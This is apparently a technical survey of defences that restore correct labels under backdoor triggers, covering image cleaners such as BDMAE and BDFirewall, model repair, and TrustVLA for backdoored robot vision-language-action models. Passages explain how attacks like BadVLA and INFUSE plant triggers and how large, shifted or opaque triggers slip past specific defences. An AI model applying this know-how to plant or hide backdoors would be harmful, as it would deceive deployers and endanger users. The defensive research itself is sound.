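A defence that cleans only suspicious pictures has to detect the trigger, remove it and then classify what remains. Let $d$ be the share of triggered pictures it detects and $r$ the share of those from which it removes enough of the trigger to stop the backdoor. Let $a$ be the accuracy on pictures where removal succeeded, $b$ the accuracy where it failed, and $c$ the accuracy on pictures the detector missed. Then

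$$\text{PA}=d\,\big[\,r\,a+(1-r)\,b\,\big]+(1-d)\,c .$$

Suppose a defence detects 98% of triggered pictures and correctly classifies 55% of those after restoring them. If the network assigns the target label to every missed picture, poisoned accuracy is 0.98 × 0.55 = 53.9%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 55%. The trigger may also barely work on the missed pictures. If the network labels all of them correctly, poisoned accuracy is 55.9%.

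The 55% can have different causes. For example, removal might succeed on 90% of the detected pictures, with 60% accuracy on those and 10% on the others (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55). Better removal would then raise accuracy by at most 5 points. The remaining errors could come from lost content, bad repainting or a classifier that handles partly hidden objects poorly, and of these only lost content cannot be fixed.

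Published results usually combine these causes in one number, such as the 80.61% for Februus on a sticky note covering a quarter of the picture. To help separate the causes, researchers can ask people to identify the same partly hidden objects, or give the defence the exact position of the trigger.

### What people can still recognise

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, compare people with networks that have no backdoor. They cropped pictures of objects in 23 classes from videos where other things often block the view. They trained the networks only on unobstructed objects. They then asked 20 people to label 200 pictures each from a set of 552, and excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same pictures.

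| Who labels the picture | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

Swin is a transformer, a network that divides the picture into small squares and learns which to combine. Mixup is a training technique that blends pictures. The other two are convolutional networks.

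Kassaw and colleagues use human accuracy to estimate what an optimal classifier could achieve. This estimate is only a minimum, because a better observer might use details that people overlook. People recognised four out of five objects that were more than half hidden, so covering most of an object doesn't necessarily make its label unrecoverable. Lost content can't explain why VGG-16 was 25 percentage points less accurate than people on the same pictures.

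The 80% doesn't carry over to other tasks. A striped leg may be enough to identify a zebra, but a cheek is rarely enough to pick one person out of 2,622. The 80% also came from fairly large, sharp pictures. On the full test set, which includes small and blurry objects, Swin with Mixup scored 59.7% when more than half of the object was hidden.

Kassaw and colleagues also ran a test closer to trigger removal, in which they covered objects with boxes of random size and position and filled the boxes in different ways. When more than half of the object was hidden, ResNeXt-50 correctly labelled 57.4% of pictures with black boxes but only 26.7% with zebra-print boxes. Both kinds of box followed the same rules for size and position, so they hid about the same amount of the object. The extra errors must therefore come mostly from the network's response to the print, perhaps because "zebra" is one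 of the 23 labels. Replacing a distracting pattern with plain black could double this network's accuracy without restoring any hidden pixels. For Swin with Mixup, the same change would raise accuracy by only about 3.5 points.

### Solid patches and thin lines

The shape of the covered area also matters. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanted lines, which they call diffuse occluders because the object remains visible through the gaps. At equal coverage, diffuse patterns reduced Swin's accuracy relative to people's more than solid boxes did. For solid boxes at high coverage, people and Swin were about equally accurate. Diffuse patterns put Swin at a disadvantage of about 9 percentage points at the highest level, where 70% to 90% of the object was hidden.

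In a further test, Kassaw and colleagues covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture with a regular pattern of squares, from 1 to 16 pixels wide. The gap between Swin and people was larger with squares up to 4 pixels wide than with bigger ones, and it almost disappeared with 16-pixel squares. They suggest that this is because Swin typically divides the picture into 4×4-pixel patches. On this explanation, a large occluder fills whole patches, which the network can learn to ignore, while a fine pattern partly covers nearly all of them. Attention maps from a similar network fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the patch size.

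In each of these small human tests, five people labelled 50 pictures each. If those 250 pictures were spread evenly over three patterns and four levels of coverage, there were about 21 for each combination, and a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Fine patterns probably destroy less information than solid patches of the same total area. When single hidden pixels alternate with visible ones, the hidden pixels can usually be estimated roughly from their neighbours, whereas a solid patch can hide a whole eye. So a fine pattern may allow more labels to be recovered in principle, yet still cause a network to make more mistakes.

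This suggests that, with a watermark like the one on VGG-Face, an ordinary network performs far below what the surviving content allows. Testing a clean network on watermarked faces would therefore underestimate the limit on label recovery. The comparison is loose, though, because the watermark covers 7% of the picture and is probably partly transparent, while the lines in the study were solid and hid at least 10% of the object. VGG-Face is also a convolutional network, so an explanation based on Swin's squares doesn't directly apply to it.

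### A defence for robots

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of locating the trigger separately when defending robot controllers. These controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. A triggered picture has no single correct label in this setting, so the closest equivalent of poisoned accuracy is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task with the trigger in view. An attack counts as successful if the robot fails, in any way, at a task it could otherwise do.

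Fu and colleagues test two attacks. The first, *BadVLA* (2025), trains the visual part of the model to give triggered pictures very different internal features from clean ones, then trains the rest of the model on clean data only. When the trigger appears, the robot starts normally but gradually drifts off course. The second, INFUSE (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, *Inject Once Survive Later*, 2026), plants the backdoor in the parts of the model that change least when a user adapts it to new tasks. Its triggers are everyday objects such as a blue mug.

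TrustVLA divides each picture into a 16×16 grid. For each square and each layer of the model, it passes the internal values through the model's output layer, which produces a score $z_k$ for each of $K$ possible outputs. It then computes

$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},\qquad u=\frac{K}{E+2K}.$$

The uncertainty $u$ is close to 1/2 when the scores provide little evidence for any output, and falls towards 0 as the evidence grows. In clean pictures, $u$ varies from square to square, but a trigger makes it nearly uniform in the later layers. TrustVLA combines several statistics of $u$ and $E$ into one detection score and reports a trigger if that score exceeds a threshold set on clean attempts.

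To find the trigger, the system looks for squares that receive more attention in the later layers than in the model as a whole. It temporarily masks small groups of these squares and keeps only groups whose removal brings the score back below the threshold. It then repaints one of these groups that lowers the score a lot relative to its size. If no group passes, the system reports a fault without attempting a repair.

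The main tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove, with 500 attempts per suite and condition. Without a defence, every triggered attempt failed. The results for BadVLA were:

| Task suite | Triggers detected | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Success with trigger, true region supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 500 of 500 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
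| Object | 500 of 500 | 99.0% | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| Goal | 489 of 500 | 97.8% | 88.6% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 500 of 500 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 91.6% |

TrustVLA was active in all of these attempts except those in the last column, where Fu and colleagues gave the repainting step the trigger's actual position. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean attempts. For INFUSE, TrustVLA detected the trigger in all 500 attempts in each suite, and the robot succeeded in 97.4%, 97.4%, 93.4% and 86.6% of them, with the suites in the same order.

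### Separating location errors from lost content

Giving the defence the trigger's true region removes location errors, but the defence still can't see what the trigger covers. If label recovery stays low, the cause must be lost content, poor repainting or both. If it returns to its normal level, the defence had mostly been painting over the wrong area.

Across the four suites, the robot succeeded in 1,939 of 2,000 attempts without the trigger and 1,804 with it, a loss of 135. Supplying the true region raised the total to 1,921, recovering 117 of those attempts. Up to 11 of the 117 could be due to triggers the detector missed in the Goal suite, and the rest were probably due to errors in locating the trigger. The remaining loss of 18 attempts, or 0.9 percentage points, covers everything that repainting couldn't restore, and is small enough to be chance.

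On LIBERO-10, TrustVLA detected every trigger but still lost 8.8 points, 7.6 of which were recovered when it used the true trigger region. In a smaller test of 50 triggered attempts on this suite, all five failures occurred in two tasks: placing a mug and a pudding beside a plate, and putting a book into a compartment. Both tasks require the robot to see several objects close together, so painting over slightly too much of the image can hide something it needs.

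Choosing how much of the image to mask is hard because a larger mask removes more of the trigger in some scenes but more of what the task requires in others. Fu and colleagues also tried extending the mask to neighbouring squares if removing them had a similar effect on the score. In 200 attempts per suite, this raised the success rate on LIBERO-10 from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on Goal from 86.5% to 74.0%.

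### How large the robot triggers are

These triggers are small compared with the patches that cause the most trouble for image classifiers. TrustVLA limits the masked region to 16 of the picture's 256 squares, about 6% of its area. *BadVLA* tests patches covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the picture, and the 10% patch wouldn't fit inside the mask.

The near-complete recovery with the true region therefore shows that these triggers covered little essential content. The same may not hold for a patch covering a quarter of the scene, or for a small one stuck on the object that the robot has to pick up. Repeating the test with larger triggers, placed first beside the object and then on it, would show when lost content becomes the main problem.

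Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a real robot arm running a different model, π0.5, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. With the trigger in view, the backdoored robot completed 1 of 30 attempts at putting toy strawberries into a bowl. TrustVLA raised this to 15, close to the 17 it completed without the trigger. But a robot without a backdoor completed 26, so the attack had also damaged ordinary performance, which cleaning the picture can't repair. In a block-stacking task, TrustVLA raised success from 1 to 24 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 without the trigger.

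Fu and colleagues exclude two kinds of trigger from their claims about recovery: filters that change the whole picture, and triggers that can't be separated from the objects the robot needs. For these, they intend TrustVLA to raise an alarm and stop the robot.

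## How well do methods that clean the image restore the true label?

In cases where TrustVLA would stop the robot, methods that clean images for a classifier usually still return a label, and most of their papers report how often that label is correct. The methods do well on small solid patches and on patterns so faint that a little noise disrupts them. They do worse on stronger patterns that cover the whole image, and there is very little evidence on large solid patches.

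### BDMAE

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presents BDMAE, a method for defenders who can only send pictures to a network and read the labels it returns. These defenders have no clean pictures and don't know whether the network has a backdoor.

BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a separate network trained to fill in hidden parts of ordinary photographs. The autoencoder takes a 224×224 picture and divides it into a 14×14 grid of squares. It can paint a plausible picture when only a quarter of the 196 squares are visible. BDMAE enlarges smaller pictures to fit the grid and works as follows:

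1. Hide a random 75% of the squares, repaint them with the autoencoder and record the network's label for the result. Do this 25 times, in five groups of five.
2. For each group, assemble a picture from repainted squares only and compare it with the original. Squares that look different get a high image-based score.
3. Give a square a high label-based score if the label often changes when that square is hidden.
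4. Refine both scores by repainting connected groups of suspicious squares and checking the label again.
5. Average the two scores, repaint the most suspicious squares and classify the result.

If $x'$ is the original picture, $\tilde x_o$ the assembled picture from group $o$, $\tilde x_j$ the repainted picture for mask $m_j$ and $f$ the network, the two scores are

$$S^{\text{image}}=\frac15\sum_{o=1}^{5}\big(1-\text{SSIM}(x',\tilde x_o)\big),\qquad S^{\text{label}}=\frac1{25}\sum_{j:\,f(\tilde x_j)\ne f(x')} m_j .$$

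SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two pictures and equals 1 where they match.

Sun and colleagues use two scores because each suits a different size of trigger. A 3×3 trigger in the corner of a 32×32 picture touches four squares of the grid, and a random mask hides all four about 31% of the time. For a trigger that touches nine squares, the chance falls to 7%, or about two of the 25 masks. The label-based score gets weaker as the trigger grows because part of the trigger almost always stays visible. The image-based score doesn't depend on the label, and a larger trigger leaves a larger difference between the original and the repainted picture.

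This advantage probably shrinks as triggers get larger. The image-based score works only if the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the trigger, which is unrelated to the rest of the picture. But if a white square covers 49 of the image's 196 tiles, about 12 white tiles remain visible under each mask. Given 12 white tiles close together, the autoencoder may well fill in the hidden tiles between them with white too, so that the reconstruction matches the trigger. The triggers in published tests are too small to show whether this happens.

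### Refinement and the 25% limit

In each refinement round, BDMAE selects half of the highest-scoring squares. It starts with the top-scoring square and favours neighbours of squares it has already selected, because it assumes that triggers are usually continuous. It then repaints the selected squares. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the repainted squares by 0.05 and lowers those of the other half by 0.05. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse. After ten rounds, the trigger should stand out more clearly.

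BDMAE doesn't have to find the whole trigger to restore the true label. In one example, the trigger consists of coloured curves across a picture of a dog. BDMAE removes the red curve and leaves a blue one, and the network then recognises the dog.

To produce the final picture, BDMAE repaints every square whose score is above a threshold. It does this for five thresholds from 0.6 down to 0.4 and averages the results. If more than 25% of the squares exceed the lowest threshold, it raises all five. Sun and colleagues reason that a trigger shouldn't dominate the picture, and they restrict the method to local triggers that occupy a small area.

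The limit allows BDMAE to repaint at most 49 squares. A 16×16 trigger on a 32×32 picture becomes 112×112 pixels after enlargement. If it lines up with the grid, it fills 7×7 = 49 squares. If the attacker shifts it by one original pixel both horizontally and vertically, it touches 8×8 = 64 squares, and BDMAE has to leave at least 15 of them unchanged. The VGG-Face watermark covers only 7% of the picture, but it would also exceed the limit if its strokes touched more than a quarter of the squares.

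### BDMAE's results by trigger size

Sun and colleagues tested solid patches up to 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The table compares the full method with versions that use only one of the scores.

| Trigger | Coverage | Clean accuracy | ASR | Poisoned accuracy | Poisoned accuracy, image score only | Poisoned accuracy, label score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1, coloured | 0.1% | 93.0% | 0.6% | 90.7% | 73.4% | 91.0% |
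| 2×2, white | 0.4% | 92.3% | 1.5% | 90.0% | 84.2% | 90.1% |
| 3×3, coloured | 0.9% | 92.9% | 0.5% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| 3×3, white | 0.9% | 92.6% | 0.8% | 90.5% | 84.1% | 90.2% |

Poisoned accuracy was below 3% for each of these triggers before cleaning and close to clean accuracy afterwards. The image score improves with size for coloured triggers, as expected, but colour also matters. On GTSRB, a version with a larger autoencoder reached 98.3% on the coloured 3×3 trigger and 91.8% on the white one.

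On 224×224 photographs of faces, the triggers were 15×15 icons, which cover 0.4% of the picture and are slightly smaller than one square of the grid. Poisoned accuracy ranged from 87.0% to 93.5% across five icons with the larger autoencoder, but fell as low as 52.9% with the image score alone. None of these triggers is large, so the results don't show that the image score can handle a large trigger.

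Cleaning can lower accuracy on pictures without a trigger. On 100 ImageNet classes, the version with the larger autoencoder reduced accuracy on them from 82.3% to 69.5%, below its 73.9% on triggered pictures. As with Februus, a likely reason is that the method repaints parts of the object when there is no trigger to find. Accuracy fell by about as much on a network with no backdoor, from 82.7% to 69.8%.

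Sun and colleagues also report results for "Blended", but their version is a faint 15×15 patch of random pixels in the corner, not an overlay on the whole picture. On ten ImageNet classes with this trigger, BDMAE's poisoned accuracy was 68.0% or 73.1%, depending on the autoencoder. Slightly shrinking the picture and padding the edges gave 83.3%.

### Adding noise to the whole picture

Other methods clean the whole picture, so they don't have to find the trigger. DiffPure, originally a defence against imperceptible changes to a picture, adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. If $z$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha$ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains, the noisy picture is

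$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z .$$

The diffusion model then generates a clean image consistent with what remains of the input. A lower $\bar\alpha$ destroys more of the trigger but weakens the object by the same factor.

If black is −1, white is 1 and $\bar\alpha$ is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A checkerboard that changes each pixel by 0.08 shrinks to a difference of 0.076, less than a quarter of that standard deviation. A white patch on a mid-grey background still differs from it by 0.95, three times the standard deviation. For the noise to hide the patch as well as it hides the checkerboard, $\bar\alpha$ would have to fall to about 0.05. Then even a black digit on a white sign has a contrast of less than half the standard deviation, so the diffusion model has to guess the digit. This pixel-by-pixel comparison understates how well a large shape survives,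 because a network can combine evidence from many pixels.

In tests on 500 pictures per dataset, Sun and colleagues found that DiffPure left an attack success rate of about 16% on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 1% for BDMAE, even though the triggers were tiny. DiffPure also changed the features or expressions of some faces, and it removed the digits from some traffic signs but left the trigger visible. Its diffusion model expects 256×256 pictures, so resizing may cause part of the damage to smaller ones.

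ZIP and SampDetox are meant to improve on this approach. ZIP turns the picture grey and blurs it, then uses a diffusion model to restore what these steps removed. Blurring mostly affects the edges of a large solid patch, so it does little to remove one. SampDetox adds a little noise to the whole picture (20 diffusion steps by default) and much more to regions flagged as possibly containing a visible trigger (120 steps). It therefore still has to locate a strong trigger, and Li and colleagues, who developed the rival method BDFirewall, found that it did so inaccurately.

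Their experiments also include a useful test of noise by itself. They applied 20 steps of noise and denoising to CIFAR-10 pictures with different triggers and no other cleaning:

| Trigger | Type | ASR after noise | Poisoned accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | solid 3×3 grid | 95.03% | 4.95% |
| TrojanNN | solid Apple logo | 99.95% | 0.04% |
| Blended | overlay at opacity 0.2 | 53.14% | 39.35% |
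| SIG | smooth stripes over the whole picture | 98.88% | 1.00% |
| BPP | slight change to the colours | 1.02% | 83.01% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 1.35% | 84.54% |

The noise works well against BPP and WaNet but barely affects the solid patches. SIG also survives it, which is more surprising because SIG changes each pixel only moderately. Its stripes are broad and smooth, so the noise averages out across neighbouring pixels, which matches the earlier rough calculation for faint overlays. A trigger can therefore resist noise because it is opaque or because it is spread over many pixels.

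Li and colleagues also reran the full ZIP and SampDetox methods. Poisoned accuracy on BadNets was 17.28% for ZIP and 71.90% for SampDetox, but on the Apple logo it was only 6.47% for ZIP and 22.95% for SampDetox. SampDetox did better on WaNet, at 83.85%. These figures come from competitors, so they may not show either method at its best. The pattern is still plausible, because the 20-step test shows the same contrast between strong and faint triggers.

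### BDFirewall's three stages

BDFirewall uses a different technique for each of its three visibility classes and applies all three techniques to every image. It cleans the images without using the network it protects.

The first stage removes solid patches. Li and colleagues train a segmentation network on pictures with random triangles, squares and circles pasted onto them, filled with solid colours, mosaics or noise. The network learns to mark the pixels that belong to the original picture, and a second network repaints the rest. Unlike Februus and BDMAE, this stage looks for content that doesn't fit the picture, whether or not it affects the label. It could find a trigger that Grad-CAM misses, but it might also remove a harmless sticker.

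The second stage deals with overlays. A network receives a picture mixed with a practice pattern at an opacity between 0.1 and 0.4 and learns to output only the pattern, while for a clean picture it should output black. Li and colleagues call this "de-cleaning" because it treats the real picture as noise and the trigger as the signal. BDFirewall then subtracts the estimated pattern from the picture.

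Subtraction doesn't fully reverse the mixing, though. If a pixel of brightness 200 lies under an overlay pixel of brightness 50 at opacity 0.2, the mixture is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. If the network correctly estimates the overlay's contribution as 10, subtracting it leaves 160, which the defender would still have to divide by 0.8 to get back to 200. The published formula has no such step, so even a perfect estimate would leave the picture darker and with less contrast than the original. This may explain a small part of the errors on overlays.

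The third stage adds light noise and removes it with 20 diffusion steps, the same process as in the noise table. It has to come last because noise hides the edges that the first stage uses to find a patch. When Li and colleagues put this stage first, poisoned accuracy on BadNets fell from 84.73% to between 60% and 63%.

### BDFirewall's poisoned accuracy for each attack

The following results are for CIFAR-10. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of triggered pictures that received a wrong label other than the target.

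| Trigger | Coverage | Opacity | Clean accuracy | ASR | Poisoned accuracy | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3×3 grid | 0.9% | 1 | 87.13% | 2.38% | 84.73% | 12.9% |
| Label-consistent, four 3×3 grids | 3.5% | 1 | 87.63% | 1.42% | 87.28% | 11.3% |
| TrojanNN, Apple logo | not given | 1 | 88.77% | 2.25% | 84.72% | 13.0% |
| Input-aware | varies, not given | 1 | 86.51% | 3.47% | 82.83% | 13.7% |
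| Blended | 100% | 0.2 | 88.52% | 4.01% | 74.69% | 21.3% |
| Low-frequency | whole picture | low, not given | 88.27% | 4.41% | 79.26% | 16.3% |
| SIG | whole picture | additive stripes | 87.78% | 1.95% | 74.71% | 23.3% |
| ISSBA | whole picture | varies | 91.87% | 0.93% | 90.72% | 8.4% |
| BPP | whole picture | varies | 87.82% | 1.27% | 82.77% | 16.0% |
| WaNet | whole picture | warp | 85.59% | 2.77% | 84.44% | 12.8% |
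| WaveAttack | whole picture | varies | 84.57% | 2.76% | 80.69% | 16.6% |

BDFirewall does about equally well on all eleven triggers when judged by attack success, but its poisoned accuracy varies between them. Among pictures with SIG stripes, the attack works on fewer than 2%, yet nearly a quarter get a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose.

Clean accuracy is a useful comparison because the clean pictures go through the same three stages as the poisoned ones. The gap between clean and poisoned accuracy is 2.4 percentage points for BadNets, 13.8 for Blended and 13.1 for SIG. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 160×160 pixels, the gap for Blended is larger, with clean accuracy at 86.90% and poisoned accuracy at 67.31%, while the attack success rate is 7.93%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy is 59.31% on clean pictures and 38.59% on pictures poisoned with SIG.

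The recovery limit for faint patterns suggests that the original content mostly survives under these overlays, so much of the loss must come from imperfect separation of the pattern from the image or from damage during cleaning. A stronger version of SIG, which changes pixels by up to 40 of 255 brightness levels, reduced poisoned accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59.12%. Li and colleagues attribute this to damage from removing such a strong pattern, but a defender who knew the stripes exactly could subtract them without losing much of the image.

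For solid patches, BDFirewall loses accuracy mostly because it also runs its second and third stages. With only the first stage, poisoned accuracy on BadNets was 90.67%, close to the undefended network's clean accuracy of 91.33%. Adding the other two reduced poisoned accuracy to 84.73%. A defender who knew that the trigger was a small patch could skip them, but BDFirewall is designed for defenders without that knowledge.

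These results give little evidence about large solid patches. The largest patch with a stated size is the set of four grids, which covers 3.5% of the picture. Li and colleagues also tried a 5×5 grid, covering 2.4%, and got a poisoned accuracy of 84.02%. They designed the first stage's training for triggers much smaller than the clean area. The triggers that cover the whole picture are weak enough for much of the object to show through.

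The stages also cannot remove a trigger that is an ordinary feature of the object. In one attack, the trigger is a car's green colour, which makes the network misclassify the car. BDFirewall fails on this attack because nothing in the picture looks out of place.

### Stopping the attack with noise alone

Li and colleagues tried to speed up the third stage by using fewer denoising steps. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the results were:

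| Denoising | ASR | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, standard method | 2.38% | 84.73% |
| 5 steps, faster method | 0.53% | 81.78% |
| 1 step, faster method | 0.25% | 44.15% |
| none, noise left in the picture | 0.17% | 29.93% |

The last version has the lowest attack success rate and the worst poisoned accuracy. The network gives about 70% of the triggered pictures a wrong label other than the target, because it classifies noisy pictures poorly.

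### Learned filters

BDFirewall's first two stages are trained without the suspicious network. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a filter together with that network, so that the filter learns to keep what the network needs to predict the correct label. The filter then processes every picture.

Their first method, Variational Input Filtering (VIF), compresses the picture into a short random code $z$ and rebuilds it as $x^\circ$. For a clean picture $x$ with true label $y$, training minimises

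$$-\log p(y\mid x^\circ)+\lambda_1\|x^\circ-x\|+\lambda_2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards the correct label and the second rewards a close copy of the picture. The third penalises codes that differ from a standard random distribution $p(z)$, which limits how much information about the picture can pass through. The filter should discard details that help neither the label nor the copy, ideally including the trigger. However, a plain white square takes little information to describe, even if it is large, so compression alone may not remove it.

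Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF) also trains on artificial triggers. One network generates triggers designed to produce a chosen label even after filtering, and the filter learns to turn the altered pictures back into the originals. As the filter improved, the generator tended to produce triggers with a larger norm, a measure that combines area and opacity. Do and colleagues found that these triggers made training harder because the altered picture no longer resembled the original, so they set a fixed limit on the size of the generated mask.

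Do and colleagues describe their defences as "quite robust" to large-norm triggers. This claim partly concerns Filtering-then-Contrasting, a variant they consider especially useful for such triggers. It classifies each picture with and without the filter. If the labels agree, it returns the unfiltered label; otherwise, it reports a trigger and discards the picture. The variant avoids the filter's harm to accuracy on most clean pictures, but it doesn't recover the true label of any triggered picture it detects. Success with this variant therefore means detecting triggered inputs, although VIF and AIF on their own try to recover the label.

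Both filters need more access than BDMAE or BDFirewall, because training them requires gradients from the suspicious network and correctly labelled clean pictures. In their main experiments, Do and colleagues trained the filters on 70% of each dataset's test set, although they also tried smaller amounts.

### Inferring the label without cleaning the picture

A defence can also leave the trigger in place and look for traces of the true class inside the network. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an "in-flight" defence of this kind, meaning one that works while the network is in use. A model detector must first find the target label $t$ and estimate the trigger.

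The estimated trigger may look nothing like the attacker's, but the defence assumes that both activate similar features deep in the network. The defender adds the estimated trigger to clean pictures of every class except the target, leaves the target class's clean pictures unchanged, and records the features of all these pictures in the layer before the output. For each class $c$, the defender fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions with parameters $\theta_c$ to that class's features.

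When the network gives a new picture $w$ the target label, the defence computes

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f_L(w)\mid\theta_c\big),$$

where $f_L(w)$ is the picture's feature vector. If $\hat c=t$, the defence accepts the label. If $\hat c$ is another class, such as "ship", it reports a trigger and returns "ship" as the true label. Each picture therefore produces both a detection result and a label.

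The tests below include the square and the watermark from the VGG-Face attack, on a smaller network trained to recognise 20 people from PubFig.

| Data | Trigger | Triggers detected | Clean pictures flagged | True label inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one white pixel | 94.54% | 0% | 63.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 white square | 99.92% | 0% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | faint chessboard | 99.97% | 0% | 69.46% |
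| PubFig | square | 98.56% | 14.28% | 71.94% |
| PubFig | watermark | 100% | 14.28% | 55.07% |

The defence detected every watermarked picture but identified the right person in only 55% of them. This most directly measures the difference between detecting a wide trigger and recovering the true label. A random guess among the 19 people other than the target would be right about 5% of the time, so the features still contain a good deal of information about the face.

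The watermark may have done worse than the square because it lies over the face, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The estimated trigger may also be a poorer substitute for the watermark than for the square. The defender had only five pictures of each person to fit the distributions, compared with 100 per class on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't give the coverage of either trigger in this test. The remaining 15 test pictures per person provided at most 285 triggered pictures for each trigger, so the 17-point difference is probably more than sampling error. The false-positive rate of 14.28% is much less certain, since it could come from two mistakes in 14 clean pictures.

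Label recovery can be poor even when the trigger is small. The single white pixel hides 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, yet the defence found the true label only 63% of the time. Nearly the whole object is visible, so the problem must lie in the network's features or in the fitted distributions. The same may be true for some of the watermarked faces.

### Comparing the methods

The table shows results for selected triggers. The networks, datasets and definitions of a successful repair differ, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better method. The ZIP, SampDetox and BDFirewall rows are comparable because Li and colleagues ran all three on the same CIFAR-10 attacks. A dash marks a missing value, and "cleans all" means that the method processes every picture without first deciding whether it has a trigger.

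For the in-flight defence, the attack success rate is the share of triggers it missed, since pictures with missed triggers keep the target label. The Februus and TrojanDec rows use the results described earlier. The row for Februus on the sticky note is the only one with both a patch over a quarter of the picture and a figure for poisoned accuracy.

| Method | Data and trigger | Coverage | Opacity | Triggers detected | ASR | Poisoned accuracy |
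|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | CIFAR-10, 8×8 flower | 6.3% | probably 1 | cleans all | 0.25% | 90.08% |
| Februus | GTSRB, enlarged sticky note | 25% | probably 1 | cleans all | 1.93% | 80.61%, probably on triggered pictures |
| TrojanDec | STL10, 16×16 patch | 25% | probably 1 | 98.97% | 4.39% | – |
| BDMAE | CIFAR-10, 3×3 white patch | 0.9% | 1 | cleans all | 0.8% | 90.5% |
| BDMAE | faces, 15×15 icons, average | 0.4% | 1 | cleans all | 1.6% | 92.0% |
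| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, patches up to 3×3 | up to 0.9% | 1 | cleans all | about 16% | – |
| ZIP | CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.9% | 1 | cleans all | 81.10% | 17.28% |
| ZIP | CIFAR-10, Blended | 100% | 0.2 | cleans all | 29.30% | 30.70% |
| SampDetox | CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.9% | 1 | cleans all | 14.12% | 71.90% |
| SampDetox | CIFAR-10, Blended | 100% | 0.2 | cleans all | 54.34% | 38.10% |
| BDFirewall | CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.9% | 1 | cleans all | 2.38% | 84.73% |
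| BDFirewall | CIFAR-10, Blended | 100% | 0.2 | cleans all | 4.01% | 74.69% |
| In-flight defence | PubFig, square | – | – | 98.56% | 1.44% | 71.94% |
| In-flight defence | PubFig, watermark | – | – | 100% | 0% | 55.07% |

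## Does repairing the model restore the label better than cleaning the image?

A defender who has the network's weights can retrain the network to ignore the trigger instead of cleaning each image. This avoids the errors that Februus and BDFirewall make when locating the trigger and repainting the image. A repaired network can also use the image content visible through a partly transparent watermark, which methods that cut out the marked pixels discard.

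Repairing the model leaves the trigger covering part of the image, so accuracy is still limited by what remains visible. Repair also needs more access than a cleaning method like BDMAE, because retraining requires the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images.

The results depend heavily on the trigger. Repaired networks identified the right person for about 90% of faces with the VGG-Face watermark, but they were much less accurate on pictures with a faint image blended over them.

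### Retraining on restyled pictures

ConFoc, a 2020 method by Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, separates a picture's content (its shapes) from its style (its colours and textures). If a network trains on the same face in many styles, always with the same name, only the shapes help it predict the name. The researchers expect this training to weaken the features that the network has learned for the trigger.

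The defender starts with a "healing set" of clean, labelled pictures and makes several new versions of each one. To give a picture $x$ the style of another picture $b$, ConFoc starts from random pixels $z$ and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lambda_c\,\|F_j(z)-F_j(x)\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|G_i(z)-G_i(b)\|^2 .$$

$F_j$ is the output of layer $j$ in a separate network trained on ordinary photographs, and $\lambda_c$ sets how closely $z$ must keep the content of $x$. $G_i$ is a table, computed at each of five layers, of how strongly each pair of features occurs together anywhere in the picture. The table ignores position, so it describes texture but not layout. ConFoc also makes a version of $x$ using only the content term, without any borrowed style.

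The defender then retrains the network on the originals and all the new versions. None of these pictures contains the trigger, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or whether the network has a backdoor. On a clean traffic-sign network, the procedure raised accuracy from 97.91% to 98.37%. A defender could therefore use ConFoc as a precaution on a network whose trigger is too large for *Neural Cleanse* to detect.

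After the repair, the classifier can be given either the original picture or a restyled copy. Restyling takes about 3.1 seconds per picture with the optimiser, or 0.015 seconds with a network trained in advance for one style. When Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava restyled the inputs without retraining the classifier, the attacks still worked.

### The square and the watermark after repair

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava tested ConFoc on the two released VGG-Face networks. They chose 40 of the 2,622 people, including the target, and avoided people whom the networks often misidentified. The healing sets ranged from about 17 pictures per person to 50, which was 5% of the original training data for those people. They tested on 20 other pictures of each person. The results below are for pictures without restyling.

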